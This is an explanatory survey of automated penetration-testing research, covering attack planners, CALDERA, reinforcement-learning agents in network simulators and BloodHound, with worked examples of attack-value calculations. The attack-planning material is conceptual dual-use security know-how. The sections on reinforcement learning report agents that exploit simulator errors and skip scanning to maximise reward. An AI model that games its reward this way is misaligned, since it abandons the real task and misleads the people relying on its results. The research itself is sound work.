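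Suppose that, in the toy network, inner is worth 100 points and each step subtracts 10. Step B works half the time, so an attacker who already controls middle can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 points. Middle contains nothing valuable itself, but it is worth 40 points as a way to reach inner. Step A works 80 per cent of the time, so the whole attack is worth 0.8 × 40 − 10 = 22 points.

On the networks of up to six machines that Sarraute and colleagues could check, this shortcut's attacks were worth about 2 per cent less on average than those from the full POMDP, and 14 per cent less in the worst case. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, the shortcut finished in less than 37 seconds. But the average loss had grown with the number of machines, to about 4 per cent for six, and no one could compute the full solution for 100 machines to measure the loss there.

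They also left for later a comparison between the new method and the simpler planner that Core Security was already using. Seven years later, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* still called it uncertain whether the POMDP approach performed better than classical planning. In *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017) tried contingent planning as a compromise between the two. A contingent plan has a different branch for each thing the attacker might observe.

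### The missing starting belief

Someone has to give a POMDP planner a probability for each configuration before the attacker has observed anything. If these initial probabilities are wrong, the planner can produce a bad plan even when it updates them correctly.

Sarraute and colleagues assumed that the tester knew the network perfectly at the end of the previous pentest, and they estimated what had changed since. On any given day, each program might stay as it was, move to the next version or jump to the latest one, with probabilities the researchers had estimated by hand.

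Small errors in these estimates compound over time. If a program has a 2 per cent chance of being updated each day, the chance that it is still the old version after 30 days is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. If the daily chance is really 4 per cent, that falls to 0.96³⁰, or about 29 per cent. An exploit that works only on the old version would therefore seem almost twice as likely to work under the first estimate, and few organisations could tell which estimate was right.

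The researchers treated updates on different machines as independent, and acknowledged that this was a simplification. In many companies, one administrator looks after hundreds of similar machines, so a human intruder who found an old program on one of them would immediately see that the others were more likely to have it too.

A more basic problem for predicting real attacks is that the starting belief came from a previous pentest, which an outside attacker has never done. Hoffmann wrote that the belief should ideally capture what different kinds of real hackers know. He suggested using the results of common scans as a substitute, but said that where to get the belief was "still wide open". Attack graph tools had needed facts about every machine, and the facts they had were often wrong. The POMDP instead needed reliable probabilities for those facts, which were at least as hard to find.

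### A 30 per cent chance, tried ten times

Giving each exploit a probability of success is a much simpler way to deal with uncertainty. Core Security could take these probabilities from its existing statistics on how often each exploit worked on machines with particular scan results. *Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2012) describes a planner that used such probabilities and handled up to 1,000 hosts. Hoffmann examined the same idea as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the attacker always knows which machines it controls but not whether the next exploit will work.

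His example is an exploit with a 0.3 chance of success. In the MDP, each attempt is independent, so an attacker who tries ten times will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, and with enough attempts success is almost certain.

But the figure of 0.3 describes a group of machines. Imagine 100 machines that look identical in a scan, of which 30 have the configuration that the exploit needs. The first attempt succeeds on those 30. Further attempts on the other 70 all fail, because those machines still lack that configuration. The chance of taking over a randomly chosen machine stays at 30 per cent no matter how often the attacker tries.

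Hoffmann allowed the attacker to use each exploit only once on each machine. This stops the endless retries, but the MDP still treats different exploits as independent, even when they depend on the same setting. If two such exploits each have a 0.3 chance of success, the attacker's calculated chance of succeeding with at least one is 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent. If the setting decides both outcomes, the true chance is 30 per cent. A POMDP avoids the error because the first failure changes the attacker's belief about the setting.

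Retrying an exploit occasionally helps, because its success can depend on what the machine is doing at that moment, but Hoffmann considered such cases infrequent. Whether or not a planner is involved, a success rate measured across many targets cannot be used to predict the result of repeated attempts against one of them.

### Planning one step at a time

All of these methods finish planning before the attack begins. Researchers at MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, rejected this approach. *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes their program, which imitates an intruder who has already broken into one machine and is trying to get further into the network. They tested its planner against other methods in a simulation. The work led to CALDERA, an open-source tool that carries out its actions on real computers so that defenders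 can see how well their network resists them.

Miller, Alford and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, explain why they wanted to mix planning with action. An exploit either works or fails, so a planner can prepare for both outcomes. But an intruder who takes over a machine and looks for stored login details might find none, or several, including some for accounts the intruder had never heard of. No one can write a branch of the plan for an account they don't know exists. Miller and colleagues call this unbounded uncertainty. A POMDP in its usual form does not solve the problem, because the modeller has to list every possible state in advance.

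CALDERA therefore worked in a loop. It listed the currently possible actions, built several short plans, scored them, and carried out only the first action of the best plan. Then it recorded what had happened and planned again. A plan's score was the sum of each action's value divided by its position in the plan, so early gains counted for more. For example, two actions worth 6 and 2 points scored 6/1 + 2/2 = 7 in that order, but 2/1 + 6/2 = 5 in reverse.

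To handle what the attacker didn't know, the researchers' first planner generated many possible versions of the unseen network, found the best next action in each, and chose the action that was best most often. This did well in simulation, where the network consisted only of accounts and machines. But CALDERA's own model had 15 types of object, some with many properties, and generating realistic values for all of them was impractical. The version they built into CALDERA instead assumed that any action that would discover new machines would find one, and continued planning from there.

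With this method, CALDERA fully compromised the researchers' laboratory networks. Miller and colleagues said they had not run rigorous trials, and that computation grew explosively as the planner looked further ahead or was given more actions. The results showed that a planner could work without a map of the network, but they covered only small networks that its developers had prepared.

CALDERA later abandoned this kind of planning because, as Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022) report in *CALDERA*, developers were adding actions faster than anyone could write the full descriptions a planner needs. By then the tool came with nearly a thousand actions, and its new planners ran through them in a fixed order or in set stages, without working towards a goal. The reason for the change had little to do with search, and it is good evidence that hand-written attack knowledge was still a serious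 obstacle. Core Security could reuse a catalogue in which every exploit had precise requirements, but CALDERA's actions covered much more varied behaviour and came from many contributors.

Planners also needed explicit rules for discarding information that an action had made outdated, such as the password for an account that was now locked. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that language models handle this more easily because they can ignore some of their earlier information about the network without a rule for each case.

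### Simulating a human hacker

Core Security's practitioners said the ideal tool would point out the attacks a real attacker would attempt. Hoffmann took this to mean that the ultimate aim was to simulate a human hacker realistically, which he thought was arguably "AI-complete", or as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

One of his reasons was that hackers deal with people. They may chat with employees on social networks while researching a target, or send one of them a convincing email. A program that did this well would have to pass as human in conversation, as in the Turing Test, and this would be only part of the task. Boddy and colleagues' planner could not write a deceptive email, but it could include one in a plan because the model specified which coworker would believe it.

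Hoffmann thought even a purely technical attack needed common sense. His example was guessing a password, which depends on knowing what sort of passwords people choose. A modeller could add an action called "guess the password" to a planner, but the difficult part would be specifying when it works.

If Hoffmann was right, attack planners lacked general knowledge about people and computers, and better planning algorithms were unlikely to supply it. Their slow progress would then be a poor basis for predicting what happens when another branch of AI produces a system with that knowledge. Such a system could be dangerous without meeting Hoffmann's full standard, since an intruder can break into a network without behaving like a human hacker.

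## Why did reinforcement learning agents rarely leave the simulator?

Reinforcement learning agents needed millions of attempts to learn which attacks worked, which was practical only in a simulator. Researchers therefore still had to model attacks to build the simulator, even though the agents learned by trial and error. By 2021 agents could attack simulated networks of about 100 hosts. Agents that ran against real software usually faced five machines or fewer, and an agent that had learned to attack one network could fail on a copy with the addresses swapped.

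### Learning the value of a step

Jonathon Schwartz argued for reinforcement learning in a 2018 undergraduate thesis, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*. A planner needs the probability that each exploit will work, and Schwartz argued that software and exploits change too fast for anyone to keep those probabilities accurate. A reinforcement learning agent needs only a description of the state, a list of actions and a reward, which is a number it receives after each action. When a new exploit appeared, someone would add it to the list, and the agent would learn its effects by using it.

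For each machine, the state in Schwartz's simulator recorded whether the attacker controlled it, whether the attacker could reach it, and whether each service on it was present, absent or unknown. The agent could scan any machine or try one exploit for each service. Its reward was the value of any machine it had just taken over, minus the cost of the action. An episode was one attack, which ended when the agent had taken every valuable machine or used up 500 actions. The simulator then restored the network and the agent started again.

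The thesis used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. After every action, the agent corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose that, as before, inner is worth 100 points in the toy network and each action subtracts 10. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and start every estimate at zero. In the first episode, Step A works, loses 10 points and leads to a state with no known value, so its estimate falls to −5. Step B then works and earns 90 points, so its estimate rises to 45. In the second episode, Step A leads to a state now valued at 45. Subtracting 10 for the action gives 35, and the correction moves Step A's estimate halfway from −5 to 35, which gives 15.

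The value of inner has begun to spread back along the path. Over many episodes with smaller corrections, the estimates settle near the values that planning gave earlier, 40 for B and 22 for A, if the agent gives up whenever a step fails. The agent never sees the success probabilities behind these values, but someone has to enter them into the simulator, and the agent then makes many attempts to infer them.

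An agent could learn real success rates by practising on real machines, but this would have been much slower than using a simulator. Schwartz measured about four scans per second on two virtual machines, and a single exploit took three to five seconds. The simulator performed about 17,000 actions per second in its slowest case, a network of 480 machines. So the agent practised in the simulator, which meant a person still had to specify the machines, services, firewall rules and success rates. For randomly generated networks, Schwartz used success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, based on public ratings of attack complexity.

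Agents could also learn tactics that worked only because of mistakes in the simulator. In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing using A3C, Q-learning and DQN*, Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) pointed out that an agent in Schwartz's simulator could repeat a failed exploit until it worked. Hoffmann had found the same error in planning models. Becker and colleagues changed the simulator so that an exploit either always or never worked on a given machine.

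### NASim and CyberBattleSim

Schwartz's program became the Network Attack Simulator, or NASim, which Schwartz and Kurniawati released in 2019. It divides hosts into smaller networks separated by firewalls. The agent can scan hosts, exploit their services and try to gain fuller control of a machine it has already entered. The original version could not represent stolen passwords, so Becker and colleagues had to add that feature.

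In the thesis, three versions of Q-learning found near-optimal attacks on networks of 16 machines after two minutes of training on a laptop. Two of them began to perform worse above 18 machines, and the third above 33. These limits partly reflect the short training time. But Schwartz concluded that the approach would not scale to large networks with many exploits, and wanted more realistic simulators before anyone used it commercially.

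NASim's documentation, in *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, describes a "fairly simplified" simulator for trying out algorithms quickly before testing them somewhere more realistic. For example, the simulator gives the agent the address of every host, even when the user has chosen to hide other information.

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in 2021 as an experimental project for studying how autonomous agents operate in a simulated company network (*Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models*, 2021). It concentrates on lateral movement after the attacker has broken in. The attacker can exploit a weakness on a machine it controls, exploit one on another machine, or connect to a machine (*The MAL Simulator*, 2026). A successful exploit can reveal passwords or other hosts, so CyberBattleSim covers a part of real intrusions that the original NASim left out.

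It models defenders only in a limited way. *SoK* (Simon and Mees, 2024), a comparison of 11 pentesting agents, describes a built-in, partly random defender that tries to detect and contain the attack. But *The MAL Simulator* reports that the original version had no interface for a separate defending agent.

Windows Central's *Microsoft took a lesson from video games to secure PCs with AI* quotes Microsoft calling its CyberBattleSim simulation "simplistic" and counting this as an advantage. Agents trained in such an abstract world could not attack real systems directly, which made them harder to misuse. Their failure to leave the simulator is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could do, because Microsoft did not build CyberBattleSim to train agents for real systems.

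### More hosts, more choices

In NASim, scanning host 3 and scanning host 4 are different actions. With 16 hosts, one scan and five exploits, the agent has 16 × 6 = 96 actions to choose from, and each new exploit adds 16 more. A typical neural network for this task has one output per action, so an agent built for 16 hosts has too few outputs for 17.

Schwartz's neural network agent performed poorly when it had many exploits to choose from. In tests on 18 machines with between 1 and 51 exploitable services, it did about as well as an agent choosing at random. Schwartz attributed this to the larger neural network, which ran more slowly and so completed less training in two minutes, and to the growing number of situations along the best path.

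Later researchers had more success by splitting each decision into smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues, whose 2021 work Simon and Mees review, had the agent choose a host and an operation separately. With 100 hosts and 40 operations, this replaces 4,000 combinations with 140 options. Their agent handled 150 simulated hosts this way but barely managed 80 without the split. Tran and colleagues divided the choice among several agents and reached 4,646 actions.

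These numbers look less impressive beside the agents that attacked real software. The table gives results that Simon and Mees collected.

| Developers | Test setting | Largest network | Actions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Simulator | 100 hosts | 4,646 |
| Li and colleagues | Simulator | 95 hosts | 3,515 |
| Pham and colleagues | Real software | 5 hosts | 99 |
| Maeda and Mimura | Real software | 3 hosts | 204 |
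| Kujanpää and colleagues | Real software | 1 host | 38 |

Li and colleagues' agent had 3,515 operations across 95 hosts, or 37 per host, about as many as Kujanpää and colleagues' agent had for its single machine. The simulators' lists of operations were long mostly because they repeated the same few operations across many hosts. A human tester's choices are far more varied, because each tool has many settings and the tester can write new commands. No simulator in this comparison offered a similar range.

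### Hidden information and misleading rewards

An attacker who sees only part of a network has to remember what earlier scans found. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant, which is false when a scan's result is visible for only one step. *Learning Robust Penetration-Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) explains that an agent must then either keep a history or maintain a belief about the network's state, as in the POMDPs that planning researchers had used.

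Of the simulator agents that Simon and Mees compared, only Li and colleagues' EPPTA took hidden information into account. The others usually avoided the problem by treating the state as fully known. Simon and Mees thought it made little sense to show a pentesting agent all the vulnerabilities it was supposed to find. When the code was unpublished, they could not always tell whether developers had switched on the simulators' options for hiding information.

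Agents that attacked real software had no such shortcut. Kujanpää and colleagues' agent began with no information about a Windows computer and kept a record of its previous actions and the output of its commands. It exploited every weakness the researchers had included. This shows that reinforcement learning could handle hidden information, though the agent attacked only one machine and had only 38 possible actions.

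The reward also caused trouble, because an agent maximises it whether or not that produces sensible behaviour. Becker and colleagues gave 100 points for each compromised host and deducted one point for a scan and three for an exploit. Agents trained on one unchanging network memorised which exploit worked on which host, so they learned to skip scanning, which only lost them a point. This was the best policy in the simulator, but it was useless for a tester facing an unfamiliar network.

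Some developers added a large penalty for touching a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders use to catch intruders. Simon and Mees doubted that what the agent learned from this penalty would transfer, because a real honeypot doesn't signal to intruders that they have made a mistake. They also warned that an agent rewarded only for reaching particular machines has no reason to look for weaknesses anywhere else.

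A simulator could even give the agent information by ending the episode. NASim stopped the attack once the agent had taken every sensitive machine, but a real intruder does not know how many there are. In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) made the agent decide when to stop, but they left learning that decision to future research. In their own experiments, they allowed the agent 20 actions instead.

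### Five hosts in a different order

Becker and colleagues tested memorisation directly. Each of their networks had five hosts, including the attacker's, and they rearranged the other four in all 24 possible orders. In a real network, this would amount to giving the machines new addresses, which a human tester would hardly notice. But an agent trained on only one version of a network could not solve the others.

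They compared three learning methods. Basic Q-learning stores its estimates in a table. Deep Q-learning (DQN) calculates them with a neural network, which should help it recognise similar situations. A3C trains several copies of an agent in different environments at once and combines what they learn.

DQN could solve one version of a network, but when it trained on two versions, none of 384 agents with different settings achieved an acceptable result. This result seems too poor to represent DQN in general, especially since its longest runs had one million training steps, compared with eight million for the other methods. But Becker and colleagues got the same failure with a second implementation.

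Q-learning solved all 24 versions of only one of the three networks. The best A3C agents solved all 24 versions of each network. A single A3C agent learned all 72 versions after the researchers increased its training from 8 million steps to 200 million.

These agents had practised on every version they had to solve. To test generalisation, Becker and colleagues trained A3C agents on some versions and tested them on the rest, adding training versions until the agent could solve all 24. The agents needed 20, 18 and 12 training versions for the three networks. The network that took 20 is the cleanest test, because the other two contained a pair of identical empty hosts. Swapping those hosts changes nothing, so some seemingly new versions were copies of ones the agent could have trained on.

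After practising on 20 arrangements of that network, the agent generalised to four new ones. Becker and colleagues reasonably reported this as generalisation, but it was very modest, because the new arrangements only reordered the same machines, services and weaknesses.

### Scores from familiar networks

Most earlier work did not include even this test. Janisch and colleagues found that researchers commonly trained and tested an agent on the same unchanging network and measured how many steps it needed to learn the best attack. This measures how quickly an agent learns one network through repetition, but it is little help in predicting how the agent would perform in a pentest, where it gets one attempt at a network it has never encountered.

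An agent can practise on the toy network until it always does A, then B. It will then score perfectly on that network, even if it has learned nothing about how to find a route. On a new network with a different route, it may do no better than chance. A score from the training network therefore does not show whether an agent has learned to explore or has only memorised a route.

Researchers often compared their agents with one that chose actions at random, a weak baseline that made the scores harder to interpret. In one of Schwartz's 16-machine networks, the random agent reached all the valuable machines in 97 per cent of attempts, because it was allowed 500 actions and faced no defender. The trained agents were much more efficient, but their success rates of 90 to 100 per cent were weak evidence of skill. Becker and colleagues made a better comparison, with an existing tool that followed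 fixed decision rules, and their best agents needed fewer actions than the tool.

Simon and Mees could not say which of the 11 agents was best because developers had used different scenarios, rewards and modified simulators, and many had not released their code. Even papers that compared a new agent with older ones often tested them under different conditions. The published papers show that agents could solve many simulated problems, but give only a rough idea of how much the methods improved.

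### From simulated hosts to virtual machines

An emulator runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, so it is more realistic than a simulator but much slower. Researchers hoped to train agents in a simulator and then move them to an emulator. The developers of CybORG, another simulator, described a matching emulator in 2021 but never published it. They told Janisch and colleagues by email that they had discontinued it.

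Janisch and colleagues completed such a pair, NASimEmu, by extending NASim and connecting it to an emulator that translated each of the agent's choices into commands for a standard pentesting tool. The emulator offered six services, five of them exploitable. To discourage memorisation, the simulator shuffled the hosts' identifiers at the start of every episode and could generate networks of different sizes.

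Janisch and colleagues compared two neural network designs. A common design that read the computer network as a fixed table did well on the training scenarios but poorly on new ones with different layouts and sizes. A second design, which did not depend on the number of hosts, did well on both, though they called this initial evidence. In a separate experiment, an agent trained only in the simulator successfully attacked machines in the emulator.

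The experiment showed that an agent's choices could control real attack tools, but Janisch and colleagues went too far in taking it as proof that the simulator was realistic. They had designed the two systems so that everything possible in one was possible in the other, and neither included stolen passwords or an active defender. The simulator also assumed that an exploit would work whenever the right service was present, although real services differ in their settings and patches. The experiment did not show that the agent could deal with a network its designers had not prepared.

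PenGym (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also extends NASim to virtual machines. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical limit for both PenGym and NASimEmu at 16 hosts. That is about the size of the largest networks in early attack graph research, and far smaller than a company's network.

### A new network for every attempt

Another approach was to vary the training networks more. In domain randomisation, the simulator generates a new network for each episode, so memorising one doesn't help. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues combined domain randomisation with meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. StochNASim, a 2025 extension of NASim, varied the number of hosts between episodes, but only up to eight hosts.

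Agents need even more practice when they train on varied networks, and NASim was too slow to provide it. Simon and colleagues rebuilt it as NASimJax, which runs on graphics processors and can simulate thousands of networks at once. NASimJax performed up to four million actions per second, 80 times as many as NASim. It generated random networks of 16, 26 or 40 hosts and guaranteed that each had a solution.

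Two standard learning methods did about equally well on networks of 16 and 26 hosts. On networks of 40 hosts, after a billion training steps, one solved about 37 per cent of the test networks and the other about 15 per cent. The test networks came from the same generator as the training networks, and the software blocked many choices that could not work. Simon and colleagues wrote that neither result amounted to "a meaningful policy".

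Changing which networks the agent practised on gave much better results. The alternative methods returned to networks where the agent still had a lot to learn, instead of always generating a new one. In one comparison, agents with a form of memory trained on densely connected networks of 26 hosts. Those that practised on new random networks solved about 19 per cent of the test networks on average, while those using any of three alternative methods solved more than 90 per cent. With 40 hosts, agents using one of these methods solved about 72 per cent after training on the most densely connected networks.

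Training on sparsely connected networks worked best for networks of 26 and 40 hosts, even when the test networks were denser. Sparse networks often contained only a few reachable hosts, so the agent could learn short attacks before attempting longer ones. An agent that always trained on hard networks seldom succeeded and had little to learn from, so varying the networks at random was not enough.

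These experiments all ran in simulation. The test networks differed from the training networks in how densely they were connected, but had the same number of hosts and the same proportion of weaknesses. NASimJax omitted defenders, the timing of exploits and the details of individual vulnerabilities. Simon and colleagues left open whether agents trained in NASimJax would work in NASimEmu, PenGym or a real company's network.

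### The method or its training grounds?

The NASimJax results suggest that poor training environments caused much of the failure to generalise. With the same learning method, network size and amount of training, a better choice of training networks raised the success rate from 19 per cent to more than 90. Researchers who trained agents on one unchanging network could not have discovered this, and their poor results on new networks reflect the training more than the limits of reinforcement learning.

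But reinforcement learning was also why researchers relied on such simple environments. At four actions per second, the speed Schwartz measured for scans on virtual machines, a billion training steps would take about eight years. Even the eight million steps that Becker and colleagues used for a network of five hosts would take 23 days, and longer with exploits included. Running many virtual machines in parallel would help, but each one needs far more computing power than a simulated host, and someone may have to reset the machines after an attack.

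Faster simulators make practice quicker but no more realistic. An agent that starts with no knowledge can learn about passwords, unreliable exploits or suspicious administrators only if someone has built them into the simulator. Simon and Mees recommended building small simulators for specific tasks, as Kujanpää and colleagues had done, but doubted that this would work for large environments. Each added detail takes modelling work, which had also limited attack graphs and planners.

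The gap between simulation and reality is therefore mainly a problem for agents that must learn everything about intrusion in a simulator. Language models learn much of it from text, so they should depend far less on simulators.

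## Why did the tools change security practice so little?

Parts of the field did make progress. Core Security sold an attack planner from 2010, CALDERA became an established tool for defence exercises, and BloodHound, released in 2016, made it routine to search a company's access rights for routes an intruder could take. But none of these tools replaced human testers, and better planning algorithms had little to do with the success of CALDERA or BloodHound. It helped more that a program could collect most of the data and a person could judge the results.

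### A planner with paying customers

In December 2010 Core Security released Core Insight Enterprise, which used technology from its pentesting tool, Core Impact, to test whole companies. The user chose something to protect, and the product calculated likely attack paths to it, then ran the attacks to see which worked, according to Network Computing's *Core Security Offers Enterprise-Level Automated Pen Testing* (2010). Prices started at $150,000 for up to 10,000 targets. Early users included more than a dozen Fortune 500 companies, according to Core Security's press release *CORE INSIGHT give customers visibility into their security standings* (2010).

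One early user, the security director of an e-commerce company, told Network Computing that he had run about ten times as many tests because he could automate them, but he didn't expect automation to replace manual testing entirely. His figure doesn't show how much the planner contributed, since a tool that repeated the same tests on a schedule would also have increased the number.

Sarraute, who worked on the planner, wrote that the project began with the question of how to make Core Impact easier to use and less dependent on the user's expertise. But the analyst Network Computing interviewed thought the new product would suit organisations that already did their own pentesting. The planner also relied on human judgement. Hoffmann reports that Core Security had adapted it to return several attacks for a person to consider, because the best attack in such a crude model might not be the best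 in practice.

### CALDERA repeats what people choose

MITRE's *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform* describes how security teams use CALDERA. They build a profile of a particular attacker and run it in their own network to see where the network is vulnerable, or use CALDERA to train defenders. Livesay's *MITRE, with CISA backing, updates cyber tool to test against adversary threats* (2023) reported that the US government's cybersecurity agency backed an extension for industrial equipment in 2023. MITRE Engenuity's *tinker turla soldier spy* explains how developers adapted CALDERA to replay an attack that a human team had first carried out to evaluate security products.

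In these uses, people decide what kind of attack to run before CALDERA starts. lolcads' *Cyber Adversary Emulation* (2024), which introduces an extension to CALDERA, criticises the standard planners for making the same decisions every time and sometimes behaving unrealistically. Predictability is useful to a team that wants to change one defence and repeat the same attack, but it is a drawback for anyone trying to find out what a real intruder would do.

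CALDERA is therefore good evidence that security teams wanted to automate attacks, but much weaker evidence that they wanted a program to plan them, especially since people kept using the tool after its developers dropped goal-directed planning.

### BloodHound and a solved problem

Most large companies use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, groups and computers. It records permissions that no one designed as a whole. An account may belong to a group that administers a computer on which a more powerful user is logged in. Each of these conditions may be harmless by itself, but together they can give an intruder a route from an ordinary account to control of the network.

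Andy Robbins, Will Schroeder and Rohan Vazarkar were red teamers, testers who imitate a determined attacker, and they used to look for such routes by hand. The abstract of *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, the 2016 DEF CON talk in which they presented BloodHound, calls the usual method "manual and often tedious". In SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* (2026), Schroeder recalls spending days or even a couple of weeks piecing together a route of eight to ten steps. Robbins described the problem to a friend, who recognised it as elementary graph theory and, as Schroeder remembers it, said it had "been solved for decades".

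The first BloodHound graph had only three kinds of object (users, groups and computers) and three kinds of relationship (group membership, administrative rights and logged-in sessions). Robbins's prototype used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. This kind of search was not new, since Phillips and Swiler had proposed finding shortest paths in attack graphs in 1998.

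The difference came mainly from the data. Schroeder says the team chose Active Directory partly because any ordinary user account could read most or all of the information they needed. A program could therefore collect in a few hours what earlier researchers had often entered by hand. The relationships also needed far less modelling than exploits. If a group administers a computer, its members can control it, so no one has to estimate the probability that an exploit will work.

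BloodHound also used a simplified model. When its creators added more detailed permissions, they ignored rules that deny access because they had hardly seen any in their clients' networks. This could have caused errors in other networks, but the choice was based on real ones. Attack graph researchers, by contrast, had often simplified their models to make the computation manageable, without being able to check what they lost.

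Microsoft researchers had built something similar seven years earlier. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) analysed an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, and found that an attacker who took over almost any machine could go on to take over many others. Their program suggested permissions to remove and learned from an administrator's decision to accept or reject each suggestion. After a few hours of the administrator's time, the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation had fallen by 96 per cent.

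Microsoft shut Heat-ray down because it could not work out how to make money from it, according to a second-hand account by Robbins in the talk *BloodHound* (2017). Heat-ray had the same advantages as BloodHound, since a program could collect its data and a person made the decisions, but these were evidently not enough to keep the project going. BloodHound's creators built it in their spare time for their own work and gave it away, so it did not need a buyer.

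Robbins said that BloodHound had cut a two-and-a-half-week process to an hour. BloodHound only finds routes, but other developers had already written programs that carried them out automatically. Defenders began using BloodHound to find and remove the same routes. SpecterOps (2025), which develops BloodHound, reports that the tool has since expanded well beyond Active Directory, including to Microsoft's cloud accounts.

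*Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) provides some independent evidence of how widely testers used these tools. It reports interviews with 12 security testers, mostly from Central Europe. Five mentioned BloodHound, compared with eight for the most popular vulnerability scanner. Neither Core Impact nor CALDERA appears in the paper's table of commonly named tools. This is only a rough indication of popularity, because the sample is small, several of the testers specialised in websites, and CALDERA is aimed largely at defenders.

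### Old results under new names

Planning researchers and security researchers sometimes solved the same problem without realising it. Hoffmann's example is the relaxed planning graph, which a planner builds by ignoring every effect that makes a fact false. In the toy network, the graph's first layer contains outside, the second adds middle and the third adds inner. Hoffmann and a colleague published a planner based on this idea in 2001. A year later, Ammann and colleagues reinvented the graph and the method of extracting a plan from it.

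Hoffmann found a similar overlap in attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller goals. Many were equivalent to a problem AI researchers had already studied, but he knew of only one pair of authors who had pointed this out. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) still showed how to translate earlier planning models into its own definition of the problem.

Sarraute found industry and academia "often disjointed", though he credited two series of workshops with bringing security and AI researchers together. Duplicated effort between academic fields probably did little harm, since Ammann and colleagues had their result within a year. The gap between researchers and testers seems to have done more. BloodHound's creators struggled with a route-finding problem that attack graph researchers had described 18 years earlier, and learned the solution from a friend.

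Researchers also knew little about the testers they hoped to help. Happe and Cito knew of no earlier empirical study of how testers choose their attacks. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) later cited their finding that security researchers concentrate on discovering new vulnerabilities, while testers mostly use known ones and insecure settings. Attack planning suited testers' work in this respect, because it also combined known weaknesses.

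### Confidential networks and home-made tests

Information about a real network's weaknesses is dangerous to share. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because the data would have shown an attacker how to break into it. Core Security also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and Hoffmann wrote that describing its product in detail would have broken confidentiality.

Many researchers therefore tested their methods on networks they had invented. Of the 18 entries in Lippmann and Ingols's table of attack graph research, five describe the test networks as artificial and several others report no test network. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues ran their large tests in a simulator their company had built, which worked so closely with the pentesting tool that the tool could not distinguish simulated machines from real ones. *HARMer* (2020) found that researchers had proposed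 several complex planning strategies but had used only a few to automate attacks, and had tried the rest in isolation, without a real network.

Researchers can use an invented network to measure how quickly a program runs, but not whether it would find the weaknesses that matter in a real company, because they decided which weaknesses the network has. This helps explain why published papers contained many more measurements of speed than of accuracy.

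Confidentiality only partly explains the missing tests. Sommestad and Sandström avoided the problem by testing MulVAL on a cyber range, though their defence research agency could arrange such an exercise more easily than a university department could. Other researchers may have lacked the money for one, or had no reason to spend it because they could publish without a realistic test.

### Live systems and repair lists

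System owners had good reason to be wary of automated attacks. *LLMs as Hackers* notes that automated tools often look for vulnerabilities without exploiting them, because pentests can cause damage. Robbins warned from a consultant's perspective that exploits can crash a client's systems and alert its defenders.

The risk of disruption depends on the system being tested. Happe and Cito's interviewees considered automated tests often unsuitable for industrial equipment, where a failure could be catastrophic. Tests of a company's internal network also run on systems that people are using. But clients who want a single application tested commonly provide a separate copy that testers may damage. Fear of disruption therefore limited where an automated attacker could work but did not rule one out, since Core Insight's customers paid for a product that ran real exploits.

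Many buyers did not need to see an attack carried out. Network Computing compared Core Insight with products from RedSeal and Skybox, which modelled possible attacks from information about a company's systems. George Mason University researchers also designed their attack graph tool, TVA, to recommend which weaknesses to fix first. InformIT's *Proactive Intrusion Prevention and Response via Attack Graphs* describes TVA as available commercially "through limited distribution".

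An administrator with time to fix ten problems this week needs to know which to fix first. A crude model may be enough for that, even if it predicts poorly what an intruder could do. Companies selling repair lists therefore had limited reason to pay for the more realistic models that Hoffmann wanted.

### Seven obstacles

By about 2022, researchers had solved only part of the search problem. Successful tools had avoided some of the other obstacles by attempting a narrower task.

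| Obstacle | Where it arose | Who described it | Position by about 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search cost | Attack graphs, planning, reinforcement learning | Lippmann and Ingols | Solved for simplified attack graphs and classical planning; left for POMDPs and large simulated networks |
| Hand-written attack knowledge | Attack graphs, planning, and the simulators used in reinforcement learning | Lippmann and Ingols; Alford and colleagues | Avoided by Core Security, which had a catalogue, and BloodHound, which needed few rules; left elsewhere |
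| Incomplete network knowledge | Attack graphs, planning, reinforcement learning | Hoffmann | Avoided where a tool could collect the data first; left for outside attackers |
| Fixed set of actions | Attack graphs, planning, reinforcement learning | InformIT | Left; people had to add new actions |
| Transfer from simulation | Reinforcement learning | Schwartz | Left, apart from small experiments |
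| Absent defenders | Attack graphs, planning, reinforcement learning | Hoffmann | Left in most models; avoided in exercises with human defenders |
| Missing validation | Attack graphs, planning, reinforcement learning | Sommestad and Sandström; *HARMer* | Left, apart from a few tests |

The computation required for search was probably not the main obstacle, though it received a great deal of attention. By 2010, both attack graph tools and planners could handle hundreds of machines. If computation had been the main obstacle, this should have changed practice much more than it did.

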